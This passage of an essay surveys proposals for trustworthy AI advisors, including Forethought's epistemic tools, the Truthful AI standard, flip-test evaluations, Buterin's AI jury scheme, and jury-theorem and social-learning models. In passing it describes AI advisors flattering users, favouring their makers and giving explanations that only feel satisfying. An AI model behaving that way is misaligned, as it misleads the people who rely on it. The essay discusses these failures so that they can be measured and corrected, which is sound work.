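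Tang concedes that this would be less efficient than one system running everything. Tang worries that the single system might succeed, and that people would then lose the habit of governing themselves, much as they would lose their strength if they sent robots to the gym in their place. This is a better argument than the one from 2021, because progress in AI doesn't refute it. But it rests on a claim about psychology that the speech supports only with the gym analogy. Tang also says that some local systems will fail and that this is fine, which is easier to accept for a neighbourhood association than for a clinic. If the school, the clinic and the union all build on the same open-weight model, they may also share its mistakes.

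### Four tools on the drawing board

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society can prepare for advanced AI, describes what five such tools might look like in *Design Sketches* (2025). One would test the honesty of AI models, and the other four would help people judge what they read and whom to believe.

"Community notes for everything" extends a feature of X, where users write notes that correct or add context to posts. X shows a note only if readers from across the political spectrum find it helpful. This is a form of bridging, or ranking statements by how much approval they get from people who usually disagree. In Forethought's version, AI systems would write notes on content anywhere on the web, and other models would predict which notes most readers will find helpful, so that a note can go up before a rumour spreads. Readers' actual ratings would check these predictions.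 For example, readers of an article blaming data centres for polluted water would see a small card saying that the pollution came from farming, with a link to the evidence. Forethought guesses that a note would cost between one and ten cents per post, which is trivial for anything with thousands of readers.

The obvious way to attack the system is to manipulate its ratings. In the Oxford speech, Tang described research on "AI swarms", networks of fake personas that keep consistent identities and build relationships with real people. A swarm posing as both left-wing and right-wing readers could fake the agreement that the system requires. Some false claims would also get no note because one side will never find the correction helpful.

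Rhetoric highlighting software breaks a text into claims, looks up the works it cites, and checks for problems such as selective quotation, loaded language and misleading statistics. The reader sees faint underlining for small problems and colours for different kinds of manipulation, and can hover over a passage for a one-line explanation. Writers can run the same check on their own drafts. Forethought calculates that, at five model calls per sentence, an hour's reading would use about 3 million tokens (the chunks of text that AI companies charge for). That would cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars, so the tool makes most sense for texts that are very important or have many readers.

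Propagandists could also use the check on drafts to revise a misleading speech until nothing was underlined. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* accepts that politicians would switch to subtler language, but still counts removing crude manipulation as a big gain. That seems right for slogans, though readers might trust a smooth text with no underlining more than they should.

Reliability tracking assesses speakers. The tool collects a public figure's past statements, samples them, and sorts them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model then checks whether the factual claims match primary sources, the predictions came true and the promises were kept. Readers would see a rating in their browser for each kind of claim, with a warning about unreliable people, and could open the individual judgements behind each rating. Assessing one person's record might cost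 from a few cents to hundreds of dollars.

Forethought gives the most attention here to cheating. A pundit could protect a good score by saying only dull things or by deleting predictions that turned out wrong, so the tool would also track who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. People with bad ratings would attack the tool, and might sue its makers or launch rival trackers, so Forethought proposes a method that anyone can audit. On controversial subjects, it suggests letting users choose which sources to trust. This would reduce complaints of bias, but the tool could then rate the same senator reliable for one voter and dishonest for another.

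Provenance tracing follows a claim back to its source. The software splits documents into claims, follows each claim's citations to the original data, and scores the reliability of every link. Hovering over a statement would open a tree of its sources or a short digest of why it seems solid or contested. A tool like this could have shown that many confident answers about the midterms led back to one man's website. People could game it by forming citation cartels, groups that cite each other to look well supported, so the software would have to check for circular references. Forethought also warns that a model's small mistakes could accumulate from link to link, and that the system may not be much use until it covers a great deal.

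Forethought doesn't expect most people to seek out these tools, but hopes that browsers and social media companies will build them in, or that experts will use them on everyone's behalf, as forecasters use weather satellites. It expects the larger benefit to come from speakers changing their behaviour. Where lying is constant, people lose little by telling one more lie, but where lies are easy to spot and damage a reputation, honesty becomes the sensible policy. Both situations can be stable, much as high and low levels of corruption can be.

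### How the tools could go wrong

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* considers what will happen when AI itself does much of the work of building these tools. One of the two risks it singles out is "epistemic misalignment", in which a tool leads people away from the truth in ways they can't detect. Forecasting tools are fairly safe from this because their predictions can be checked against events. It is much harder to tell whether an explanation clarifies a question or only feels satisfying, and developers who train a tool on users' approval may get explanations that only feel satisfying. Using AI to judge the tool doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to check the judge.

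The other risk is trust lock-in. People adopt tools they trust and come to trust tools that are widely used, so a mediocre early product could become very hard to replace, particularly if its owner has a commercial reason to make it praise itself and criticize its competitors. Forethought is most worried about this with misinformation trackers, because a tool that most people trust to decide what is true has enormous influence. Such a tool would in effect be a shared AI authority.

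Forethought also worries that whoever has the best tools could use them to get richer or more powerful and so stay ahead, and that people who rely on the tools might gradually lose the ability to think critically. It wants open systems that outsiders can audit, built by organisations that don't profit from engagement or political influence. Since such organisations rarely have the most computing power, it suggests they could concentrate on publishing evaluations of other people's tools, which is cheaper. It also wants good versions in use early, even though early adoption is how lock-in begins. Building a decent misinformation tracker currently takes editorial judgement, which Forethought thinks responsible people are more likely to have. As AI takes over the work, the main requirement will be computing power, which propagandists can also buy. Some tool will have the advantage of being first,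 it argues, so people who worry about lock-in may make things worse by holding back.

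## The case for many advisors held to common tests

People who fear both a single trusted advisor and a free-for-all could accept a compromise in which companies compete, customers choose their advisor, and every advisor faces the same public tests. The car market already works this way. Dozens of firms make cars, a handful of testing bodies crash them, and buyers who know nothing about engineering can look up how each car performed. The difficulty is finding an equivalent of the crash test for AI advisors.

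### A rule against careless falsehoods

Owain Evans and colleagues, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI, proposed a common test in *Truthful AI* (2021). Under the law, it often matters whether a speaker meant to deceive, but it is unclear what that means for a chatbot. Punishing only harmful false statements would be expensive, because a court would have to trace events long after the conversation, and some victims never learn they were misled. Requiring an AI to say only what it believes leaves a loophole, because a drug company could train its chatbot only on its own press releases, and the chatbot would then believe the claims it repeated.

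Evans and colleagues therefore judge an AI by what it says rather than what it believes. Their rule forbids "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the day should have recognised as too likely to be false. The chatbot would be negligent if it told the sixty-year-old woman that her vaccine has no serious side effects after regulators had published a warning about one. If doctors discovered the side effect only two years later, the chatbot's answer would be false but not negligent, because no system could have detected the error at the time. The standard can rise over time, so a mistake that is excusable one year may be negligent a few years later.

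Two kinds of institution would enforce the rule. Certifiers would assess whether a system as a whole is reliably truthful, and adjudicators would rule on particular statements that someone challenges. Industry or governments could set up these bodies. Evans and colleagues expected strict standards to be easier to apply to machines than to people, since few would defend a chatbot's right to lie and evaluators can check its statements automatically.

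They also worried about their own proposal. Nobody knows the whole truth, so every arbiter will make mistakes. A political faction could take over the arbiter and use it for censorship or propaganda, or the official version could become so entrenched that nobody could correct it. They wanted rules that catch egregious untruths and leave AIs free to differ on the rest. They also suggested having several evaluating bodies, or decentralised ones modelled on Wikipedia and prediction markets, but noted that more bodies would give factions more chances to capture one.

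### Testing how an advisor behaves

An advisor can mislead people without saying anything false, for example by flattering them or going easy on its maker. Forethought wants an open set of standard tests for AI models, which it calls "epistemic virtue evals", with leaderboards that journalists can read.

Some of the common tests would be flip tests. An examiner asks ChatGPT how serious a safety failure at OpenAI was, then asks about an identical failure at Google. If the answers differ, the model is probably favouring its maker. To test for sycophancy, the examiner keeps the question the same and changes which answer would please the user.

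Other tests would measure calibration: things an advisor calls 70% likely should happen about 70% of the time. Forethought would use proper scoring rules, under which an advisor does best on average by stating the probability it believes. One such rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. Shulman's policy, for example, has a 70% chance of working. An advisor that says 70% scores 0.09 if the policy works and 0.49 if it fails, for an average of 0.21. An advisor that says 100% scores 0 if it works and 1 if it fails, for an average of 0.30. False confidence can therefore score better on a single question but does worse over many.

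Forethought also describes a "pedantic mode", in which software would list every claim a careful reader could take from an answer, including implied ones, and check each against sources. The model would lose marks for wording that is true in one sense and false in another.

Forethought admits that most people will never look at these scores. It hopes to reach journalists and AI developers, since developers tend to improve whatever they can measure. But developers may also learn to raise their scores without improving the behaviour, so Forethought would change the tests from time to time.

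Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, propose a comparable list for AI agents that investigate questions with little supervision. An agent should show that it is competent, make falsifiable claims, and behave in epistemically virtuous ways, while technical systems record where its information came from. Like Evans and colleagues, they set aside whether a machine truly has beliefs and ask what it does. They add that agents increasingly depend on one another, so testing each model alone is not enough. All eight work at Google, which sells one of these advisors. That doesn't make the list wrong, but competitors may want a say in how it is applied.

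### Choosing the method before seeing its answers

Lukas Finnveden thinks rivals could agree now on tests that they would reject later. In Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), he borrows John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. On many controversies, nobody yet knows which side a careful AI's conclusions will support. Two parties that disagree about whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment could therefore agree in advance to respect any method that predicts the results of unseen studies well. Once they know the method's result on the minimum wage, the losing party has a motive to find fault with the method.

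For some questions this moment has probably passed. Burn-Murdoch has already labelled the main chatbots centre-left or centre-right, and a politician who has read those labels can guess a given model's answers about taxes. The idea works better for questions that current models can't answer well, but it gives the parties no way to stop one another from backing out.

An institution might hold advisors to common tests. Finnveden points to the Congressional Budget Office as a model. It dates from the 1970s and gave the US Congress estimates independent of the president's staff. A similar agency could advise on policy using the best available AI. Alternatively, the government could require its AI systems to be neutral and honest, and a non-partisan body could verify that they are.

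How people can verify an AI depends on their resources and expertise. A rival with its own AI laboratory could repeat the developer's main experiments, or even a whole training run, while someone who doesn't understand the technical basics has to rely on track records and people they trust. Finnveden therefore wants to work out what government auditors, opposition parties and foreign allies would each need to check an AI for themselves, and to press them to acquire it. Developers would have to disclose a good deal, which conflicts with trade secrecy. Describing the short list of principles used to train a model is easier than publishing all its training data, but outsiders would still need auditors or whistleblowers to confirm the description.

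If the government and the opposition audited the same advisor together, a voter could rely on whichever auditor she trusted. This is close to Shulman's hope of building models with people from every faction. Each party could write half of the flip tests. This would catch an advisor that favours one party, but it might miss errors that suit both, such as forecasts that understate the cost of pensions.

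### Buterin's jury

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published a scheme in 2025 under the slogan "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel". *Truthful AI* had already raised the possibility of cheap checks that predict what a careful jury would decide. Buterin turns the prediction into a contest:

1. The organisers publish a long list of questions, far more than people could judge.
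2. Anyone can enter an AI, and each AI answers every question.
3. A human jury answers a small random sample, which the entrants can't know in advance.
4. The organisers compare each AI's answers with the jury's and reward the closest matches.
5. The answers of the best AI, or a blend of the best few, stand for the whole list.

An Ethereum Foundation employee illustrates the method in *Distilled Human Judgment* with the example of a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade but can grade only 100. The AIs learn what they can from those 100 and grade the rest.

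Suppose the list holds 1,000 factual claims by politicians, 500 from the Blue party and 500 from the Red, and the AIs mark each one true or false. The first AI is right 95% of the time about both parties. The second is right about 95% of Blue claims but only 77% of Red ones, because it tends to mark Red claims false. The jury checks 50 claims from each party and gets them all right. On average, the first AI matches the jury on 95 claims and the second on 86, so the first wins. It makes about 45 mistakes on the remaining 900. If the jury checked only 20 claims, the second AI would tie or win nearly a quarter of the time.

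Now suppose the jurors dislike Reds too, and wrongly call one Red claim in five false. The second AI shares their prejudice so closely that it agrees with them 95% of the time about either party. The scores reverse, with the second AI matching the jury on 95 claims and the first on about 86. The second AI wins, and its verdicts on the 450 unchecked Red claims contain more than 100 mistakes, compared with the jurors' ten on the claims they checked. Checking more claims would reduce the effect of luck but not of the prejudice, and nothing in the scheme would reveal the prejudice, because the jury is its only standard. Developers would also learn that they can win prizes by imitating the jury's dislikes.

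Ethereum has tried the scheme on a different problem, dividing money among the software projects it depends on. Jurors compared two projects at a time and said which was more valuable, and by how many times. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, by the developer who later rebuilt the voting app, describes a first trial in which about 45 jurors made some 650 comparisons over nine months. They disagreed 40% of the time about which project should rank higher. The typical juror called the better project five times as valuable, while the set of values that best fitted everyone's answers implied a typical ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. The juror had no way of seeing that, once the organisers combined this answer with the others, Solidity would have received about a quarter of all the money.

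Jurors loved the new app's AI-written summaries of each project. The app also showed them an AI's suggested winner and ratio, which the developer intended as one informed opinion they could argue with. But if jurors rely on it, the contest will partly reward AIs for resembling another AI, and humans will have less influence over the results.

Entrants can also cheat by submitting many models and collecting the prize for whichever one happens to do well. *Deep Funding*, a proposal on Ethereum's research forum, would replace the contest with a prediction market. Traders would bet on the value a jury would give each project, and juries would settle a few randomly chosen bets. Traders could stick to projects they know. A biased jury would still bias the prices, because traders make money by predicting the jury.

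### Whoever writes the test

The prejudiced jury is a small-scale example of the main objection to common tests. If every company trains its advisor to pass the same tests, the advisors all end up with the examiners' beliefs, and people choosing among a dozen brands would in effect be consulting one oracle.

Readers pressed this point when the summary of *Truthful AI* appeared on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. One noted that a sixteenth-century society using the same techniques would have built an AI that recommended leeches for fever. Another feared "Ministries of Truth" that certify the party line. People would at least learn to distrust chatbots full of obvious rubbish, this reader argued, but a certificate could persuade them to believe an official falsehood. A third worried that a system trained against a slanted test might learn to promote a political agenda, and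 could do so in places where no examiner thinks to look.

In reply, Evans and his co-authors said that bias comes in degrees, which researchers can measure and compare. They added that most questions people ask an AI, such as whether a doctor specialises in their condition, have little to do with politics, and that standards could be voluntary, with several evaluating bodies competing for users. The reader who had feared Ministries of Truth answered that each major ideology would then have its own full set of tests and advisors, and everyone in between would have to put up with some propaganda.

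Having competing examiners prevents any one of them from becoming a censor, but a voter learns little about whether an advisor deserves trust when it passes her own side's test. The tests are useful to her only if both sides accept them, so someone has to write a part that both sides share. The same applies to official rules on neutrality.

One response is to make the common part easy to inspect and change. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI knowledge be governed?*, propose this for AI tutors. Experts would maintain an open map of a subject, showing which ideas a student needs first and which mistakes are common. The map's "trunk" holds what the experts agree on, while its "branches" allow different approaches. Each entry records who contributed it, the evidence for it, and when somebody last confirmed it. A teacher who thinks the map is wrong can see whose judgement to challenge.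 The map works less well if the people who decide what belongs in the trunk all share an outlook.

Crash testers have much less of this power, because real crashes would soon expose a tester who passed dangerous cars. An examiner of AI advisors is similarly constrained only on questions where events can show the examiner wrong.

### What can be scored

Forecasts, such as who will win an election or whether a drug will be approved, are the easiest answers to test because the outcome becomes known. Researchers can test them without waiting by training a model only on text from before a certain date and asking it about later events. Citations are nearly as easy to test, since anyone can open the source and see whether it supports the claim. Consistency can be tested without knowing the right answer, for example by swapping the parties in a question and checking whether the advisor treats them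 the same way. But an advisor that makes the same mistake about both parties will pass that test.

Other questions have answers that arrive too late, such as what a pension reform will do in forty years. A reader on the Alignment Forum pointed out that open-source software and prediction markets, two of the models for decentralised checking in *Truthful AI*, both rely on quick, clear feedback. Neither can determine what causes unequal outcomes between two groups. One of Evans's co-authors granted that the distinction mattered, though he thought some academic disciplines do fairly well on complex questions.

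Common tests don't cover values, such as whether the woman of sixty should accept her vaccine's small risk. They cover only part of contested history. An examiner can check whether a telegram from July 1914 contains the words an AI quotes, but not how much of the blame for the First World War belongs to Germany. Forethought suggests marking such questions as controversial in its tracker of public figures. That helps, but deciding what counts as controversial is itself a judgement, and flat-earthers would want the shape of the Earth to be marked that way.

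A good score can also lead people to trust an advisor on subjects that weren't tested. If an advisor has the best record on elections and citations, many people will presumably believe it about the war as well, which no test has covered. Listing the untested subjects on the certificate would be more honest, but it would make the certificate less appealing in advertising.

### When trust is the scarce part

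Forethought argues that this problem will grow as AI takes over building such tools. A couple of years ago, the models were too weak. Now many useful tools would work if somebody developed them. Once AI can develop them, the main difficulty will be getting people to trust the right ones. Forethought expects this to be easiest for forecasting, where a tool can build a public track record.

Human judges become relatively expensive in that world, and Ethereum's experiment already shows the gap. An AI agent examined 13,099 links between projects and the software they use for roughly $10 to $15. Finding people to judge the results was far harder. Buterin promoted the new app's public launch, but about 20 jurors finished the whole process. The best data came from a programme lead who sat down with individual developers and talked them through the process, an approach that *Lessons from Building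 Verdict* concedes doesn't scale.

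## When many judges beat one good one

Twenty jurors checking a machine can together be far more reliable than any one of them. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved this in 1785 for a simple case. A question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Each judge independently picks the correct one with the same probability p, and the majority decides. If p is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

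For an odd number of judges n, the chance of a correct majority is the sum of this expression over every k from (n + 1)/2 up to n:

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of n, so each term is the chance that exactly k of them are right. If 11 judges are each right 60% of the time, the chances that exactly six, seven, eight, nine, ten and eleven of them are right are 22.1%, 23.6%, 17.7%, 8.9%, 2.7% and 0.4%. Adding these gives the chance that the majority is right, which is about 75%.

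An oracle that is right 90% of the time still beats these eleven. About 40 such judges would match it, and about 130 would match an oracle that is right 99% of the time. Nine judges are enough to match the 90% oracle if each is right 70% of the time, but it takes about 4,100 if each is right 51% of the time. If each judge is right less than half the time, adding more makes the majority less accurate, so polling more people is a bad way to settle a question that most people get wrong. Eleven judges who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only about 25% of the time.

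The oracle's answer can also be combined with the judges' votes. If they all err independently and both answers seem equally likely beforehand, the best rule weights each vote by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's chance of being right. An oracle that is right 90% of the time then counts for as much as 5.4 judges who are each right 60% of the time. If 40 such judges split 22 to 18 against the oracle, the oracle is probably right, but if they split 23 to 17 against it, the judges probably are. Under this rule the group is right about 95% of the time, compared with about 90% for the oracle or the judges alone.

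For many judges to beat one good one, somebody has to know how good each judge is. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) finds that independent voters are very unlikely to satisfy the theorem without this knowledge, but almost certainly will if their votes are weighted closely enough by competence. Forethought's reliability trackers could help supply those weights.

Independent advisors also have a drawback that a single oracle avoids, because people can see them disagree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often a user who consults several AI systems would see a split, defined as at least two advisors on each side. With 20 independent advisors who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the user sees a split 61% of the time. If each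 advisor is right 70% of the time, a split is more likely than a correct majority once there are 14 or more advisors. If each is right at least 80% of the time, a split is never more likely than a correct majority, however many advisors there are.

A user who takes disagreement to mean that nobody knows may go back to the single oracle. Some extra caution would be reasonable after a close vote, because fourteen advisors who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority about 94% of the time overall, but only about 85% of the time when they split 8 to 6.

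### When judges make the same mistakes

All these results depend on independence, which is hard to come by. The effect of losing it is easiest to see when judges estimate a number, such as the percentage of people over sixty who get a fever after a vaccine. Let c be the correlation between any two judges' errors. At c = 0, one judge's error reveals nothing about another's, and at c = 1 they all make the same error. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average of n judges has an error variance of

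σ² × (1 + (n − 1)c) / n

Independent judges would achieve the same accuracy with a smaller group, of size

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

At c = 0.3, 100 judges count as about 3.3 independent ones, and so do a million judges, because the effective number can never exceed 1/c. The table shows the effect when each judge's error has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

| Correlation between errors | 100 judges count as | Typical error of 100 judges' average | Typical error of an unlimited crowd's average |
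|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.0 points | 0 |
| 0.05 | 16.8 | 2.4 points | 2.2 points |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 5.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 7.8 points | 7.7 points |

An oracle that is typically off by 5 points loses to 100 judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.05, but it beats any number of judges if the correlation is 0.3. In general, if the correlation is c, an oracle beats a crowd of any size when its typical error is less than the square root of c times a single judge's. At c = 0.3, the oracle has to be a little less than twice as accurate as one judge, which is not hard for a good AI when the judges are ordinary members of the public.

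The accuracy of a majority vote is harder to predict than that of an average. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews results in which groups with the same pairwise correlations have very different chances of a correct majority. Strong positive correlation can keep the chance of a correct majority from approaching certainty, however many judges are added. Negative correlation, where some judges tend to be right when others are wrong, can make a majority more accurate than it would be if the judges voted independently.

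Judges can make the same errors without talking to one another. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that Condorcet's independence requires that only the truth link the jurors' votes. But in courtrooms and many expert panels, everyone sees the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading, a bigger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. The Ballot Brief had this effect on chatbots that relied on it for election answers.

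One could try to rescue the theorem by holding fixed the evidence and everything else the judges share, so that their remaining errors are independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a fundamental tension here between independence and competence. If the evidence held fixed is misleading, most judges may well do worse than a coin toss, and adding judges then makes the majority less likely to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes both of Condorcet's conclusions, that larger groups do better and that huge ones are almost infallible, as controversial. Under some rival theorems, a fairly small group is best.

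Shared errors also make unanimity less reassuring. If three advisors are each wrong 10% of the time and err independently, all three will be wrong together on one question in a thousand. If they always make the same mistakes, they will all be wrong on one in ten, and the user can't tell the two cases apart from three matching answers. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which people often treated correlated signals as if they were independent. They suggest comparing how often a real panel splits with how often an independent panel of the same quality would. If the real panel splits less often, after allowing for easy questions and unequal advisors, that is evidence of shared errors.

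The judges may also be copying the oracle. Suppose each judge adopts the oracle's answer half the time and otherwise judges alone, being right 60% of the time. With a 90% accurate oracle, each judge's accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, and the accuracy of a committee of 11 rises from about 75% to about 90%. But the accuracy of a very large crowd falls from near certainty to 90%, because only 30% of the judges are right when the oracle is wrong, so the majority repeats the oracle's mistakes.

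If each judge alone is right 60% of the time, a very large crowd stops correcting the oracle's mistakes once each judge copies it more than one time in six. *Bridging Dependence* (2026), which relates the influence of opinion leaders to standard measures of correlation, makes the broader point that correlated errors can erode or reverse the advantage of majority voting.

A better central oracle therefore does better than the judges when they are few, barely better than chance, or prone to the same errors, or when people can't tell which judges are good. It also becomes hard to beat once everyone consults it before voting. Keeping the judges separate is worthwhile even if the oracle is better than they are. For example, if the oracle is typically off by 5 points and its errors are unrelated to those of the 100 judges at c = 0.3, the best weighted average of the oracle and the judges would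 typically be off by only 3.7.

### Does diversity beat ability?

Besides voting and averaging, groups search for solutions. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, argued that a varied group can search better than a group of the best individuals.

Their main simulation places 2,000 points on a circle and gives each a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver has a list of three different step lengths, each between 1 and 12. The solver uses a step length to check the point that many places ahead, moves there if its value is higher, and stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher value. The next solver then starts from that point, and the group stops only when no member can find a higher value.

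Hong and Page ranked all the possible solvers and compared the ten best with ten picked at random. Over 50 trials, the best ten reached an average value of 92.56 and the random ten reached 94.53. When solvers could take steps of up to 20 places, the gap was wider, at 93.52 against 96.08. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places. But the random solvers were individually almost as good. In one run, the best of all the solvers scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3.

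Hong and Page also proved that if a large enough pool of solvers is drawn at random, with repeats allowed, there is some group size at which a random group beats the same number of top performers from the pool. The proof assumes that no solver always finds the best solution, that at least one solver can improve on each solution except the best, and that one solver is better on average than all the others.

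In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, argued that the theorem is wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. In her counterexample, two solutions have equal value and solvers can get stuck on them. Requiring every solution to have a different value fixes this. She then used a die to explain the corrected proof.

Suppose there are six types of solver, and a die roll determines the type of each one picked. A group of 50 picked this way will almost certainly include all six types, which by assumption always find the best solution together. If we instead pick 10,000 solvers and keep the 50 best, they will almost certainly all be copies of the single best type, which by assumption sometimes fails. The random group does better only because it includes every type, while the selected group has just one. An employer could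 not assemble the selected group, because real applicants are not copies of one another.

Thompson also reproduced the simulation and found that its solvers generally don't meet the theorem's assumptions. Groups that she built to be as diverse as possible did worse than the median of 200 random groups, though they should have done best if diversity had caused the random group's success.

Thompson's criticism of the proof is right, but her complaint about clones is weaker for AI than for job applicants. She remarked that ten copies of an algorithm set to paint a house would paint the same wall ten times. A million people who ask the same model how to solve a problem are much closer to that than a million people thinking for themselves. The theorem's conclusion still depends on its central assumption that somebody can always find an improvement.

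A more important assumption here is that every solver can see the value of every point, so when one member finds a better one, the whole group knows it at once. This is reasonable for designing petrol engines, Hong and Page's own illustration, because engineers can measure an engine's efficiency. In a dispute about pension reform, however, the participants disagree about which proposal is better and may reject the best one.

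Even for problems with measurable answers, whether diverse groups beat groups of the best performers depends on the terrain being searched. In Hong and Page's simulation, neighbouring points have unrelated values, so skill in one place is little help in another. In later simulations with smoother terrain, groups of the best performers did better, although a larger choice of search methods favoured diverse groups again. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* gives the same two conditions for random groups to be more varied than expert ones, namely rugged terrain and many possible methods. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models provide no reliable evidence of when. The argument for varied tools is therefore most plausible for research and invention, where people can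 test what others find.

### An oracle that everyone hears

People also talk to one another, and this can either spread good information or drown it out. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied when a large society that pools its beliefs in a simple way will arrive at the truth. Each person starts with an independent estimate that is noisy but not biased in either direction. In each round, everyone replaces their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of the people they listen to. If p(t) is the list of everyone's beliefs in round t, and T is a table of how much weight each person gives to each other person, the rule is

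p(t) = T × p(t − 1)

If the network is connected and people don't just swap beliefs back and forth forever, everyone ends up with the same belief. This shared belief is a weighted average of the starting beliefs, and each person's weight is their influence. People have more influence when influential people trust them. Google's PageRank uses a similar calculation to rank websites.

Golub and Jackson proved that the consensus approaches the truth as the network grows if and only if the most influential member's influence shrinks to zero. Otherwise that member's mistake stays in the final answer no matter how many others join.

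One of their examples fits an oracle closely. Everyone gives some weight w to a central figure and the rest to their own belief, while the central figure gives weight d to everyone else and the rest to itself. Its influence is then

w / (w + d)

In this formula, the oracle's influence doesn't depend on how many people consult it. If people give the oracle 10% of their attention and it gives them 10% of its own, it determines half of the final belief. If it gives them only 1% while they still give it 10%, it determines 91%. So an oracle can dominate a society of people who each trust it only slightly, if it hardly learns from them.

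The oracle's influence can be much smaller in a society where people talk to one another. Suppose everyone has ten friends and one oracle, people and the oracle listen to everyone who listens to them, and each divides their attention equally among those they listen to. The oracle's influence is then one twelfth at any population size. This society still fails the test, but if the oracle starts out wrong by 6 points, a very large population ends up wrong by only half a point.

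The theorem also favors the crowd by assuming that its errors are independent and unbiased, so a large enough crowd has nothing to gain from an oracle. If the crowd's errors have a correlation of 0.3, as in the table above, even an unlimited crowd is typically off by 5.5 points. An oracle that is typically off by 5 points, makes errors unrelated to the crowd's, and has half the influence would reduce this to 3.7. Golub and Jackson themselves exempt opinion leaders whose information dominates that of the rest of society.

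They also found that how quickly a society agrees is unrelated to whether it is right. People agree immediately if they all adopt one person's estimate, but they also adopt that person's error. Giving everyone's estimate equal weight produces agreement just as quickly, and in a large society the result is close to the truth. Rapid agreement after a society adopts a shared AI would therefore be weak evidence that the AI is accurate.

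### An AI that learns from the people it advises

Golub and Jackson's leader is just another member of the network. A language model combines what many people write into one answer, gives that answer back to them, and is later trained on text that its answers have influenced. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds this kind of system, an aggregator of people's beliefs, to the same model of social learning.

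Each person again starts with one independent, unbiased estimate. After the first round, person i's belief follows this rule:

new belief of i = (1 − βᵢ) × (weighted average of the beliefs i hears) + βᵢ × (the AI's current answer)

Here βᵢ measures how much the person relies on the AI. The AI's answer follows another rule:

new AI answer = ρ × (old AI answer) + (1 − ρ) × (weighted average of people's current beliefs)

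The weights in that last average, called training weights, describe how strongly each group's beliefs appear in the AI's training data. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of its old answer the AI keeps at each update, so a lower ρ moves the AI faster toward people's current beliefs. In the first round, people learn only from one another, and the AI averages their starting beliefs.

Everyone, including the AI, eventually agrees. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this consensus with the simple average of all the starting beliefs, which is the best possible estimate from the available information. They call the difference the learning gap.

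Consider two groups, a majority and a minority half its size. Two people from the same group are three times as likely to be connected as two people from different groups. A majority member therefore hears from six people in her own group for every one in the minority, while a minority member hears from three people in his own group for every two in the majority. Everyone in the majority starts with a belief of 1 and everyone in the minority with 0. Two thirds of the people start at 1, so the ideal consensus is 0.667.

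Without AI, the consensus is 0.737. The majority's views count for too much because minority members hear a lot from the majority, while majority members hear little from the minority.

Now suppose everyone gives half their weight to an AI (β = 0.5) that updates at medium speed (ρ = 0.5), and 67% of its training data comes from the majority, matching the majority's share of the population. The AI's first answer is 0.667. In the first round of talk, the majority's belief falls to 0.857 and the minority's rises to 0.4. A round later, after both groups have heard the AI, they are at 0.729 and 0.625, and the AI has moved to 0.686. All three settle at 0.691. The learning gap shrinks from 0.070 to 0.025, so this AI helps.

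If 80% of the training data comes from the majority instead, the consensus is 0.778 and the gap grows to 0.111. In this society, the AI improves on ordinary conversation when the majority supplies between about 52% and 74% of the data, and it reaches the ideal answer at about 63%. Modest overrepresentation is therefore enough to make the AI harmful, and majorities that write more online could easily supply more than 74%.

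Acemoglu and colleagues prove some of this more generally. Let π be the size of the majority divided by the size of the minority. If both groups rely equally on the AI and the majority's share of the training data exceeds π²/(π² + 1), the AI always makes learning worse. When the majority is twice as large as the minority, this limit is 80%. Above the limit, the error grows with segregation. Giving the minority more than half the weight does not reliably solve the problem. When people rely only a little on the AI, it helps at moderate levels of segregation, but it overcorrects when the groups mix freely and fails when they hardly talk to each other.

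How fast the AI updates matters because conversation has already distorted people's current beliefs. In the example with 67% majority data, an AI that updates slowly (ρ = 0.9) brings the consensus to 0.675, close to the ideal, while one that updates fast (ρ = 0.1) brings it to 0.698. The slow AI mostly preserves its first average of people's independent beliefs. The fast one keeps absorbing opinions that the majority and the AI itself have already influenced.

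Suppose the AI's designer doesn't know how segregated society is or how much each group relies on the AI, and wants training weights that improve learning in every case within a broad range. The main theorem shows that such weights exist when ρ, the weight the AI gives to its old answer, is above a certain threshold, and that practically none exist below it. The threshold is at least one half.

The proof covers societies much more segregated than the example. When the majority is twice the size of the minority, links within groups must range from more than four times to more than forty times as likely as links between groups. The test is also severe, because the same weights have to work for every level of reliance on the AI, from almost none to almost total. If the designer knows the society exactly, some middle range of training weights helps however fast the AI updates. Fast updating therefore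 doesn't guarantee harm, but a designer who has to guess what the society is like has no safe setting.

### One global AI or several specialised ones

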